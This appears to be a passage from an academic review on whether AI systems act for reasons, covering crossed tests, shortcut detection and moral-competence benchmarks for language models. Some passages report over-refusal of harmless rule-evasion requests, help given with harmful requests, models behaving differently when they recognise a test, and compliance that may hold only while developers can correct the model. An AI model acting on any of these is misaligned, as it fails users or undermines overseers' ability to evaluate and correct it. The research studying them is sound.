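Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the position of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues under both main kinds of theory about reason explanations:

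- **Causal or dispositional theories** explain an action by states that produce it or dispose someone to it. A black-box model has such states, but Graff finds it unclear how they could ground the normative attitudes that go with a motivating reason, such as taking something to count in favour of an action.
- **Interpretative theories** explain an action by showing what was good about it from the point of view of whoever decided. The person explaining must be able to say accurately why the decision seemed a good one, which assumes that the decider has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff denies that black-box models meet this condition.

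He concludes that we should describe the output of these explanation methods in causal terms, because talk of reasons could lead users to expect too much of a model and rely on it too heavily.

A distinction that Baum and colleagues themselves draw helps clarify Graff's point about normative attitudes. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert disagrees with a hiring system about an applicant called April. They might disagree about a fact, such as how much work experience she has, or they might agree on the facts but disagree about what those facts count for. For example, both may have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system counts this against April, while Herbert, who is unscrupulous, counts it in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

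The component that brakes at an empty crossing might have wrongly registered a person, or correctly registered paint and treated it as a reason to stop. As described, it has a single signal that leads straight to the brakes, so nothing in it distinguishes these two mistakes. Calling the stripes its reason, in Baum and colleagues' loose sense, adds little to saying that they caused the braking. A hiring system that stores facts separately from their weights is a better candidate for having reasons.

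### Commitment as a lasting disposition

Those who think a machine could meet the strict standard usually define acting for a reason by the role the reason plays, leaving feelings aside. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) do this with an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that citizens must be able to act *from* principles of justice "and not merely in accordance with" them. He contrasted such citizens with people who comply only while it suits them and would stop as soon as the balance of power shifted.

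Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the second group's fault is fragile compliance, not the lack of some inner feeling. On this view, acting from a principle means having a commitment to it that persists when circumstances change, including when breaking the principle would be advantageous. They add that this is easier to test in machines than in people. Researchers could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and check whether it applies the same principles in both. Nobody can rerun a person's life in this way, and Kant thought that people can't be certain of their own motives. They mention one complication but set it aside: a system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

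This account handles the ordinary shopkeeper well, since he would cheat if it were profitable. It has more trouble with cases like Markovits's fanatical dog-lover, who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have left them if his dog had needed him at the same time. She thinks the rescue still has moral worth, because its worth depends on the reason he acted on. If she is right, someone can act for the right reason without a very robust commitment.

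Behavior can also be made more robust without changing the motive behind it. Suppose an inspector stands beside Kant's shopkeeper all day and corrects every unfair price before the customer pays. Fair pricing in the shop is now very robust, but the shopkeeper's motive hasn't changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a machine's commitment could come from its training, from a document that sets out its principles, or from software that monitors the machine and blocks actions that break them. The monitoring software looks a lot like the inspector. They could answer that the software is part of the agent, whereas the inspector is not part of the shopkeeper. That may be fair, but then the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent, and the commitment belongs to the machine and software together rather than to the supervised component.

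### Recognising reasons without consciousness

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and argues that none of them requires consciousness. An agent must pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, recognise them as reasons, and be able to change its decision accordingly.

A person can identify a morally relevant fact without recognising it as a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure nobody. He might identify the injury as morally relevant, but he recognises it as a reason only if he counts it against the shorter way. Conversely, someone may know that causing pain counts against an action but fail to notice when people are in pain because they are bad at reading faces.

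Semler considers the objection that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. People often do, but they also decide from a more detached perspective, and sometimes have to act against what they feel. Semler thinks that if we learned a person had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without any influence from feeling, we would not conclude that the person was unresponsive to moral reasons. Recognition instead requires that the information feature as a reason when the agent evaluates possible actions.

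The improved braking component still fails this test, for a reason unrelated to consciousness. It only turns an image into a decision about whether to brake, without evaluating possible actions. A planner that compared braking with swerving, and gave weight to the people each would endanger, would come closer to passing. It would still be far from what Semler calls a moral agent, which must also have moral concepts and understand why its reasons matter.

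### Whether reasons can guide a language model

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models come close to this. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, regards its actions as its own, and has thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's words. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then samples one, which in his view makes the output vary but doesn't amount to choosing.

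Keshet says language models also fail Fischer and Ravizza's test, because statistical correlations rather than reasons govern what they do. But how a model learned and how it computes don't settle what it has come to respond to. A driver's visual system also learned that certain outlines go with people, and the driver can still brake in response to a person. The point about sampling doesn't settle the matter either, since Keshet notes that some models simply take the most probable continuation, and his argument is meant to apply to them too.

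Keshet gives the example of a model that says one ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them, and has no capacity to reconcile the two. Whether models do this is an empirical question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have the full capacity to act from principles, but they think leading models judge new moral cases more consistently across changes of wording than people typically do. Keshet could still rely on his claim that a model doesn't own its outputs, however consistent they are. That part of his argument is more defensible, but Fischer and Ravizza treat ownership as a separate condition, so a system could fail it and still be receptive to reasons.

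### Machines with reasons written into them

A different approach is to store reasons explicitly. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) design a trained agent that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge on a simple grid. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

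The design follows a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. It stores each reason as a rule that leads from a fact to a type of action:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

A separate ranking puts rescuing above waiting. At each step, the system collects the facts that hold and finds the rules they trigger. If two triggered rules require incompatible actions, the higher-ranked one defeats the other. The system then removes every move that doesn't fit the surviving rules, and the agent picks from the rest. So when one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, the agent must rescue the drowning person. If the agent can both rescue and wait, both rules stand.

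The system can also learn the ranking. Suppose it has both rules but hasn't ranked them. It chooses between them at random, waits, and leaves the person in the water. A "moral judge", who may be a human observer, tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the system has no rule that treats drowning as a reason to rescue, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above the rules it had just followed.

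*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to almost any AI agent. One module works out which types of action the reasons permit, the agent chooses how to pursue its goals within those limits, and a guard blocks actions that break them. The paper's example is an AI therapist with a rule to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The rule forbids disclosing where he is, so the therapist does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the system adds a higher-ranked rule requiring this. If the patient then asks it not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with a rule about following patients' wishes. Nobody has ranked these two, so the agent has to decide between them.

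In such a system, the person's drowning counts in favour of a rescue, at least in a functional sense. It favours one type of action, a stronger reason can defeat it, and criticism can change its rank. But the agent that carries the package is much like the shopkeeper with the inspector, because it still pursues its reward and the rules only limit how. Jahn and colleagues treat their system as if it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one. Small trial implementations exist, but Jahn and colleagues leave the full evaluation to later work.

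A system that uses explicit reasons can still take the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe, because something has to supply the facts. In the bridge example, each state of the grid is already labelled with the facts. GRACE infers them from what it perceives, and its detector could use stripes. If the car's highest-ranked rule is "if a person is in the road, brake", but the original component decides whether a person is in the road, the car will brake at an empty crossing and give a false reason. It will also drive past the child on the country lane without breaking any of its rules.

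The learning procedure in the bridge example would not fix this. Suppose a human judge tells the car that it should have braked because a person was in the road. The system finds that it already has that rule, so it ranks the rule above the ones it was following. But it was following none, because no fact had triggered any, so nothing changes and the car will drive past the next child as well. An automatic judge might not flag the error, since Baum and colleagues give it the same labels as the agent. In GRACE, too, the adviser's feedback revises the rules and their ranking, so somebody would still have to retrain the detector.

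The explicit rules do help an engineer find the fault. If the car records "person in the road" at an empty crossing, the engineer can tell that it got the fact wrong but gave it the right weight, like the man who knows that pain matters but can't read faces. The engineer could not tell this from the original component's single signal.

### Components, systems and persons

Guidance control includes part of the strict standard, since even weak reactivity requires a person to act *for* the reason recognised. But Fischer and Ravizza apply this requirement to the process that leads to the action, not to each part of it. A driver's visual cortex, for example, only has to register a pedestrian, and the driver's further thinking can treat the pedestrian as a reason to brake.

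Most authors who defend a strict standard also apply it to something larger than a detector. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write about weapons that decide whom to kill, and hope that their objection doesn't extend to other autonomous machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar discuss whole agents that combine a language model with software for memory and planning, and doubt that a neural network alone could ever have the capacities they describe. Semler's conditions apply to an agent as a whole, conscious or not. Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that build and use language models.

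Zerilli and Baum et al. (2022) attribute reasons to single classifiers and decision-support systems, but only in a sense that requires no awareness. Baum et al. also want a person to make the final decision in many cases and be responsible for it. Graff thinks even this use of "reasons" is inappropriate for a black-box model.

A braking component could therefore do its job without treating anything as a reason, as long as the rest of the car or its designers gave a person's presence the right weight. The component that uses stripes fails before that weighing can begin, because it never detects the child.

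## Tests that separate the fact from the feature

To find out whether a braking component responds to people or to crossings, engineers have to test it in scenes that contain one without the other.

### Four kinds of scene

The usual method is to vary the fact and the feature independently. If the fact is a person in the road and the feature is a painted crossing, each can be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Engineers run the component many times on each combination and record how often it brakes. They find the effect of the person by comparing scenes that differ only in whether a person is there, and the effect of the crossing by comparing scenes that differ only in the paint.

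The table gives invented braking probabilities for two components.

| Scene | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Person at a crossing | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person, no crossing | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Empty crossing | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| No person, no crossing | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A test on ordinary streets mostly compares the top row with the bottom row. Both components go from 0.99 to 0.02, so they both pass the test.

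Component A responds almost entirely to the painted crossing. A person in the road raises its probability of braking by 0.07 at a crossing (0.99 − 0.92) and by 0.08 elsewhere (0.10 − 0.02), an average of 0.075. A crossing raises it by 0.89 when somebody is in the road and by 0.90 when nobody is, an average of 0.895. For component B, a person raises the probability by 0.69 at a crossing and by 0.78 elsewhere, an average of 0.735, while a crossing raises it by an average of only 0.235.

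For each component, the two averages add up to 0.97. This sum must equal the difference between 0.99 and 0.02, because the probabilities for the two middle rows cancel. The ordinary test therefore measures the combined effect of the person and the crossing without separating their contributions.

Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes A from B. On the 10,000 frames from the invented town centre, A would be right in about 97.6% and B in about 98.3%. But in the 50 frames that show a person away from any crossing, A would brake in about 5 and B in about 40. Developers who checked those 50 frames separately would see the problem at once.

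Recorded frames may differ in other ways that affect braking, though. People who step into the road away from crossings may more often be children, or the light may be worse there, and either could make a component brake less. The engineers can avoid this problem with an intervention, in which they take one scene and add or remove the person, leaving everything else unchanged.

The averages can also be identical for components that behave differently. The component that brakes only when it finds both an outline and stripes brakes with probability 0.99 in the top row and, say, 0.02 in the other three. The person's effect is 0.97 at a crossing and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.485, and the crossing's average effect is the same. A component that brakes for *either* an outline or stripes, with probability 0.99 in the first three rows and 0.02 in the last, has the same two averages. The second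 component would stop for the child on the country lane and the first would not, so engineers need to look at all four probabilities.

### What the numbers show under each standard

Component A's braking does not vary with the fact of whether a person is there. It would still have braked 92% of the time if the person at the crossing had not been there, and it misses 90% of people away from crossings. Component B's braking does vary with that fact, but imperfectly. It leaves the brakes off at 70% of empty crossings and brakes for 80% of people elsewhere. That might be reliable enough for some purposes, but it is hard to defend in a car, which would miss one in five people away from crossings.

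It is less certain that B detects people through their signs. Something about the scenes with people makes it brake, but we can't tell what from the table. Each possible explanation needs another crossed test. If the engineers made those scenes by pasting people into photographs, B might be responding to the blurred edges that pasting leaves, which they could check by pasting in a dustbin. They could use a cardboard figure to find out whether an outline is enough.

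B's reliance on crossings isn't necessarily a fault in its detection, since a crossing is useful evidence when a shape ahead is hard to make out. But that doesn't justify braking at a crossing that is clearly empty.

Neither set of numbers measures whether a component treats a person as a reason to brake. The test changes only whether the reason is present, and a simple detector wired to the brakes could produce either column. To test this, engineers would have to vary the other reasons for or against braking, for instance by adding ice or a lorry close behind, and give the system another way to avoid the person. If the system gave the person's safety appropriate weight across such cases, it would satisfy the accounts that define acting for a reason by the role the reason plays, but not Graff or Keshet, who require more than good behaviour.

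### Finding shortcuts in text classifiers

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of this design for text classifiers. In its main example, a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This association in the data doesn't show whether a classifier trained on that data uses the word.

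The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a one-line program that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with one of the answers in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It turns to examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct answer. A classifier that relies on the pattern should still give the associated answer there too often.
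4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The one-line program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the associated answer then falls by a significant amount, of more than three percentage points, the system concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

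The third step uses separating cases that already exist in the data, and the fourth makes new ones.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained for the task. BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa used six. These included some that earlier researchers had found by hand, such as answering "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Three patterns associated with contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa, though both had learned from the same examples. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model used this pattern. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore weak evidence about what a component has learned.

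The method also gave a sensible negative result for film reviews, where certain words go with positive or negative ratings. BERT relied on none of the 13 such patterns that were common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that these words express the opinion the task measures. If an edit removes "dreadful" but keeps the review negative, the review has to convey the opinion in some other way, so a classifier that responds to the opinion should give the same answer.

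Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on such patterns. This suggests that relying on the patterns had caused some of its errors.

But UNMASK covers only half of the crossed design. It removes the feature and keeps the fact, like painting over a crossing while somebody is on it. A classifier that ignored both the pattern and the meaning of the sentences would show no effect in the fourth step. To rule out such a classifier, a tester must also change the meaning and keep the pattern.

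### Moral reasons among irrelevant details

A person in the road is clearly a reason to brake. Tests of moral judgment use similar methods in cases where the reasons are harder to identify.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might perform well without being competent, and they use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model that performs well is also competent.

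Later papers describe the problem in two ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that imitates the form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments behind it. These faults can occur separately, since a model could reason soundly about an unfamiliar case and then give up its conclusion when the wording changed.

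Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the paper's co-authors, explains the proposed tests in the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Models have probably seen most standard moral questions, and experts' comments on them, in training, so testers need new questions designed to defeat guessing. They should also repeat each question in different wordings and formats, and swap details in and out, both morally relevant and irrelevant. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should not change its answer when the lie moves from a Monday to a Tuesday, because the day is morally irrelevant. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

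Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to very small changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Most tests also make the relevant facts easy to find, a little like testing a braking component on pictures with the pedestrian circled. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. By their count, only one paper required models to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. Nearly all the others used prepared scenarios that left out irrelevant details.

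*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions. It tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read 12 published scenarios, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them.

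On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks. Four models did better than the humans at identifying the relevant features. The scores imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's list to the human one about 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53%.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to a person's about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek V3's 47%. The other three models did not differ significantly from people. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons for the features it had listed, so the weakness was mainly in picking out the features and, for two models, in weighting them.

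These differences are modest, and the irrelevant facts may not explain all of them. The scenarios were new, and most judges were now British rather than North American. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers scored no higher than other people, which could mean that they have no special skill at this or that the judges didn't recognise it.

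Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison by giving models the same scenarios with and without distractions. They generated 1,000 scenarios and added short emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. They tested eight newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features, and a separate program scored how similar in meaning the lists were, with a maximum score of 1.

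The distractions usually changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on their content. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the level for unrelated scenarios in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

The result is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass. A list could omit one crucial consideration and still resemble the original far more than it resembled a list about another scenario. The researchers point out that a model that always gave the same vague list would get a perfect score. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who co-wrote the study, says that moral sensitivity in short texts "basically seems solved", but allows that the test may not discriminate well enough.

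A model can also name the right features without letting them decide its answer. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, measured which actions models chose when an irrelevant short story, such as one about a foul smell, came before a scenario in which one action was clearly right. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. The stories had no significant effect when GPT-4.1, a larger model, judged other people's conduct.

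The two studies are compatible. Shaw and colleagues used mostly small models and allowed only a few characters of output in the scenarios about choosing an action, while the newer models in the other study could reason at length. A model could also list the same considerations before and after an unpleasant story but make a different choice afterward, which in Fischer and Ravizza's terms would mean that its reactivity changed while its receptivity stayed stable.

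### Changing a fact that matters

A model that ignores irrelevant details might ignore relevant ones too, so testers also need to change the facts that should affect its output.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. The researchers altered the descriptions by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the decision-maker's own family. For each alteration, they averaged the change in the probability of breaking the rule over all the scenarios, the same kind of average effect as the 0.075 and 0.895 above.

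The study tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, family ties had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3.

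Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always react to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original scenarios, the highest figure among the models the researchers single out. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35%, but its shifts matched people's more closely when the researchers spelled out benefits or described suffering. Agreement on a fixed set of cases is therefore a poor guide to whether a model responds to the same considerations as people.

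It is less clear whether the models *should* have shifted. Some philosophers think that family ties give a person special reasons to help, while others think the rule should hold regardless. Spelling out the benefits doesn't change the outcome, since the hostages' lives were already at stake in the original. A shift could mean that the model didn't respond to a reason until the text mentioned it, or that emphasis alone caused the shift. The experiment measures the effect of a change, but somebody must decide whether that change supplies a reason.

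Lazar describes another study, conducted with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, in which this is easier to decide. Users ask a model to help them get around a rule. In some cases the rule is unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority, and helping would harm nobody. In others the model would be right to refuse. Every case has the feature, a request to evade a rule, but only some include the fact that justifies a refusal.

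OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok also barely distinguished between the two kinds of case, but it tended to help, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. On this evidence, the GPT models' refusals followed the form of the request more than the reasons for and against helping. Lazar attributes this to how OpenAI trains its models rather than to a lack of ability.

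Changing the strength of a reason gives a finer test than adding or removing it. In a further study, Lazar and two colleagues took statements with a feature that makes an outcome better or worse and wrote seven versions of each, with more or less of that feature. Models then chose between each version and a set of fixed alternatives. A model that gives the feature weight should choose a version more often the more strongly the feature favours it. The best models followed this order far more closely than a model with no alignment training did, but not perfectly. This comes closer to testing whether a model treats something as a reason, because stronger reasons ought to count for more.

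Changing one fact can also reveal a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its stated reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The principle favours going straight in both versions, so it can't explain why the choice changed. The sex of the victims is the obvious explanation, but the researchers collected only one answer to each version and would need repeated runs to rule out random variation.

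### Edits that change too much

All these tests depend on the tester changing one thing and leaving everything else alone, which is often impossible. Removing a person from a photograph also removes a shadow and may leave a smudge. Changing a word in a text may alter the tone as well as the meaning.

Language models make such edits easier to produce but don't remove the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the rewritten examples that UNMASK had accepted, and the correct answer was unchanged in 94. When an example contained several of the patterns, the system usually removed them together, so the measured effect is at best an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

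An edit can also produce a case that could not occur. Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method, which changes one concept at a time, to records of breast cancer patients and found that some of the results made no medical sense. Many facts in such records depend on each other. If an edit reduced the number of affected lymph nodes to zero but left a note that the cancer had broken through a node's outer layer, the record would describe an impossible patient. A model's output for that patient may be poor evidence of how it handles real ones.

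Their remedy is to compare pairs of real records that differ in no more than two features. This avoids impossible patients, but it brings back the difficulty with recorded traffic. If two features differ at once, the comparison can't show which of them changed the answer. Real data may also contain few or no cases in which a closely correlated fact and feature separate, and the test depends on those cases.

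For the braking component, engineers can reduce the problem by using several methods with different side effects. They could erase people digitally, film the same crossing before and after someone walks over it, and stage scenes on a closed road. If the person has the same small effect in all three, smudges from the digital erasing are unlikely to explain it. Engineers can also check whether editing alone changes the output, for example by erasing and redrawing a patch of empty tarmac.

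An unrealistic scene can still be useful. If a component brakes for a crossing in the middle of a field, it is probably using the stripes. The inference is weaker when the scene is so unlike the training data that the component might behave unpredictably.

### Features nobody suspected

Engineers who had never thought about paint wouldn't compare scenes with and without it, so the crossed design seems useless for discovering unexpected shortcuts.

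Half of the design still works, because the engineers only need to decide which fact matters. When they remove the people from ordinary pictures of occupied crossings, component A still brakes 92% of the time, so they learn that something other than the person makes it brake, even if they don't know what. But this test would not expose the fault in the component that needs both an outline and stripes, because that component stops braking when the person is removed from those pictures, as it should. The engineers would discover its fault only by putting people in many different places.

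UNMASK addresses the problem by having a language model propose the features. On a set of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, its ten patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks, all except "male" and "female", without being told about the groups. A simpler method, which looked for single words correlated with toxic comments, found only insults.

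UNMASK can find only patterns that the language model proposes and that a short program can check. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the need for a program check excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. When they ran the early steps on examples of good and bad chatbot answers, one of six sets produced 95 candidates but no confirmed correlation. They could not tell whether the set had no correlated patterns or only ones that their programs could not express.

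A model's own explanations are a reasonable source of further hypotheses to test, though they can't replace the tests. Mayne and colleagues had other models predict how 18 models would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing the original explanation. The explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong, but roughly 6% to 15% of the explanations misled every predicting model.

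### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention this as a complication for their simulated votes, and Lazar expects it to affect a planned study of whether models would help users evade the unjust laws of illegitimate regimes.

All four kinds of scene in a crossed design share another feature, which is that they look like tests. The differences in the model's behaviour between scenes are real under test, but they may not carry over to ordinary use, where that feature is absent. Adding more scenarios of the same artificial kind won't help, because they look like tests too.

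Testers can try to vary this feature as well. Lazar suggests using records of real agents at work in which something morally relevant is known to have happened, and checking whether a model picks it out. These records are messier than written scenarios and look less like a test. But testers can't easily change one fact in a long record without leaving a trace, so they give up some control. They also can't easily confirm that a model takes the records to be real. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

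The difficulty hardly affects simpler components. A braking component doesn't need a concept of a test to do its job, though it could still respond to something peculiar to the test track, such as unusually clean tarmac. Filming on ordinary roads would prevent this.

### Facts and features that never separate

Sometimes the middle rows of the table can't be filled in. The electrical cabinet described earlier stays locked while a clamp meter registers the magnetic field around a wire. Engineers can observe the lock with both a current and a field, and with neither, but they can't produce a steady current without its field. Holding a magnet near the wire doesn't supply the missing case, because the magnet's field adds up to zero around the loop that the meter measures. Engineers can therefore learn only the combined effect of the current and the field, and no result could show how much each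 contributes.

The missing rows do no practical harm here, because the lock will never go wrong by following the field. The lock's behaviour is equally consistent with responding to either one, so finding out which it responds to requires physics and knowledge of how the meter works.

The problem is more serious when the fact and the feature could occur separately but testers can't safely or reliably arrange it. Suppose a language model follows its developers' instructions whenever they are able to correct it. It may do so because the instructions are sound or because correction is possible. If the developers lost control, their instructions could still be sound, but correction would no longer be possible. They can't safely give up control to test how the model would behave. They can simulate the situation, but the model may recognise the simulation.

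Behaviour can also leave a question open even when testers have a separating case. For example, moving the coin did not settle whether the CoinRun agent had detected it. Further trials with different rewards or further training might help. A more direct approach is to examine the agent's internal activations for a signal that varies with the coin.

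## Evidence from inside the component

Suppose engineers test two braking components on photographs into which they have pasted people, adding a soft shadow under each person's feet to look natural. One component detects outlines and the other detects the shadows. Both brake in the same test scenes. On a grey afternoon, when people cast hardly any shadow, only the component that detects outlines would brake.

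Two components can behave alike on every available test while computing their outputs from different features. Looking inside the components is another way to tell them apart.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An activation is the value that one unit of a network takes for a particular input. Engineers can record a component's activations on thousands of frames and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a person is in the road. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about people.

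This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the camera image contains the same information. The component that uses stripes might preserve most of the image in its first few layers, including the outline of the child on the lane, and lose everything except the paint in later layers. A probe on an early layer would detect the child, but the car would still not brake. In the town centre, a probe could predict people with 99% accuracy from an activation that responds only to crossings.

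If a probe can read the position of a moved coin from the CoinRun agent's last layers, lack of information is probably not why the agent runs past the coin. But the coin's position might still have no influence on what the agent does.

### Changing an activation

To find out whether the output depends on an activation, researchers change the activation and see whether the output follows. In a common method, activation patching, they would do this to the braking component as follows:

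1. Run the component on two scenes that differ only in whether a person is there, and record the activation in each.
2. Run it on the empty scene again, but replace the activation with the value from the scene with the person.
3. Let the later layers compute the output from the altered state, and compare it with the original outputs.

Suppose the component brakes with probability 0.99 when the person is there and 0.02 when nobody is. If replacing the activation raises the probability in the empty scene to 0.80, that one change produces 0.78 of the 0.97 difference, or about 80%. If the probability stays at 0.02, changing the activation has no effect on braking here, no matter how accurately a probe can detect people from it.

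Researchers can also replace an activation with its average over many inputs, which removes its information about the current input, or add a fixed pattern to many activations at once. All these changes can mislead, because a backup elsewhere in the network may hide the loss of one part, and the altered state may be unlike any that a real input produces.

The engineers also need scenes from the crossed design when they copy activations. If they compared a person at a crossing with an empty lane, the copied activation might represent only the crossing's stripes.

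### Moral content, judgment or the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied this problem in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", researchers can find parts of it that push the answer towards "justified" or "wrong". These parts may be responding to the moral content of the prompt, but they could also be responding to the word "morally", or to the fact that the prompt calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, as a prompt about bad manners would.

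The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases, a better and a worse version, that differ by only a word or so. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve a different kind of norm:

- **Prudence:** inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip.
- **Etiquette:** greeting or avoiding the host at a party.
- **Aesthetics:** trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion.
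- **Evidence:** verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it.

Descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, don't involve judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept 227: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

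Each phrase followed the same two introductory sentences and appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. The researchers measured the model's judgment as the probability that the next word would be one of 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus the probability of 14 disapproving ones.

They then patched the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, they ran the model on the worse phrase with that head's output copied from the model's run on the better phrase, and recorded how far the judgment moved. The main tests covered ten heads in each model, which they had picked earlier because those heads affected moral prompts more than neutral ones.

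The earlier search used a misleading comparison, because its neutral prompts had different endings from the moral ones, such as "is typically", and different answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, which suggested that most heads were specific to morality. The average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on these neutral pairs, but only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words. For the main tests, the researchers therefore measured each head's share of the total effect of all heads on a pair.

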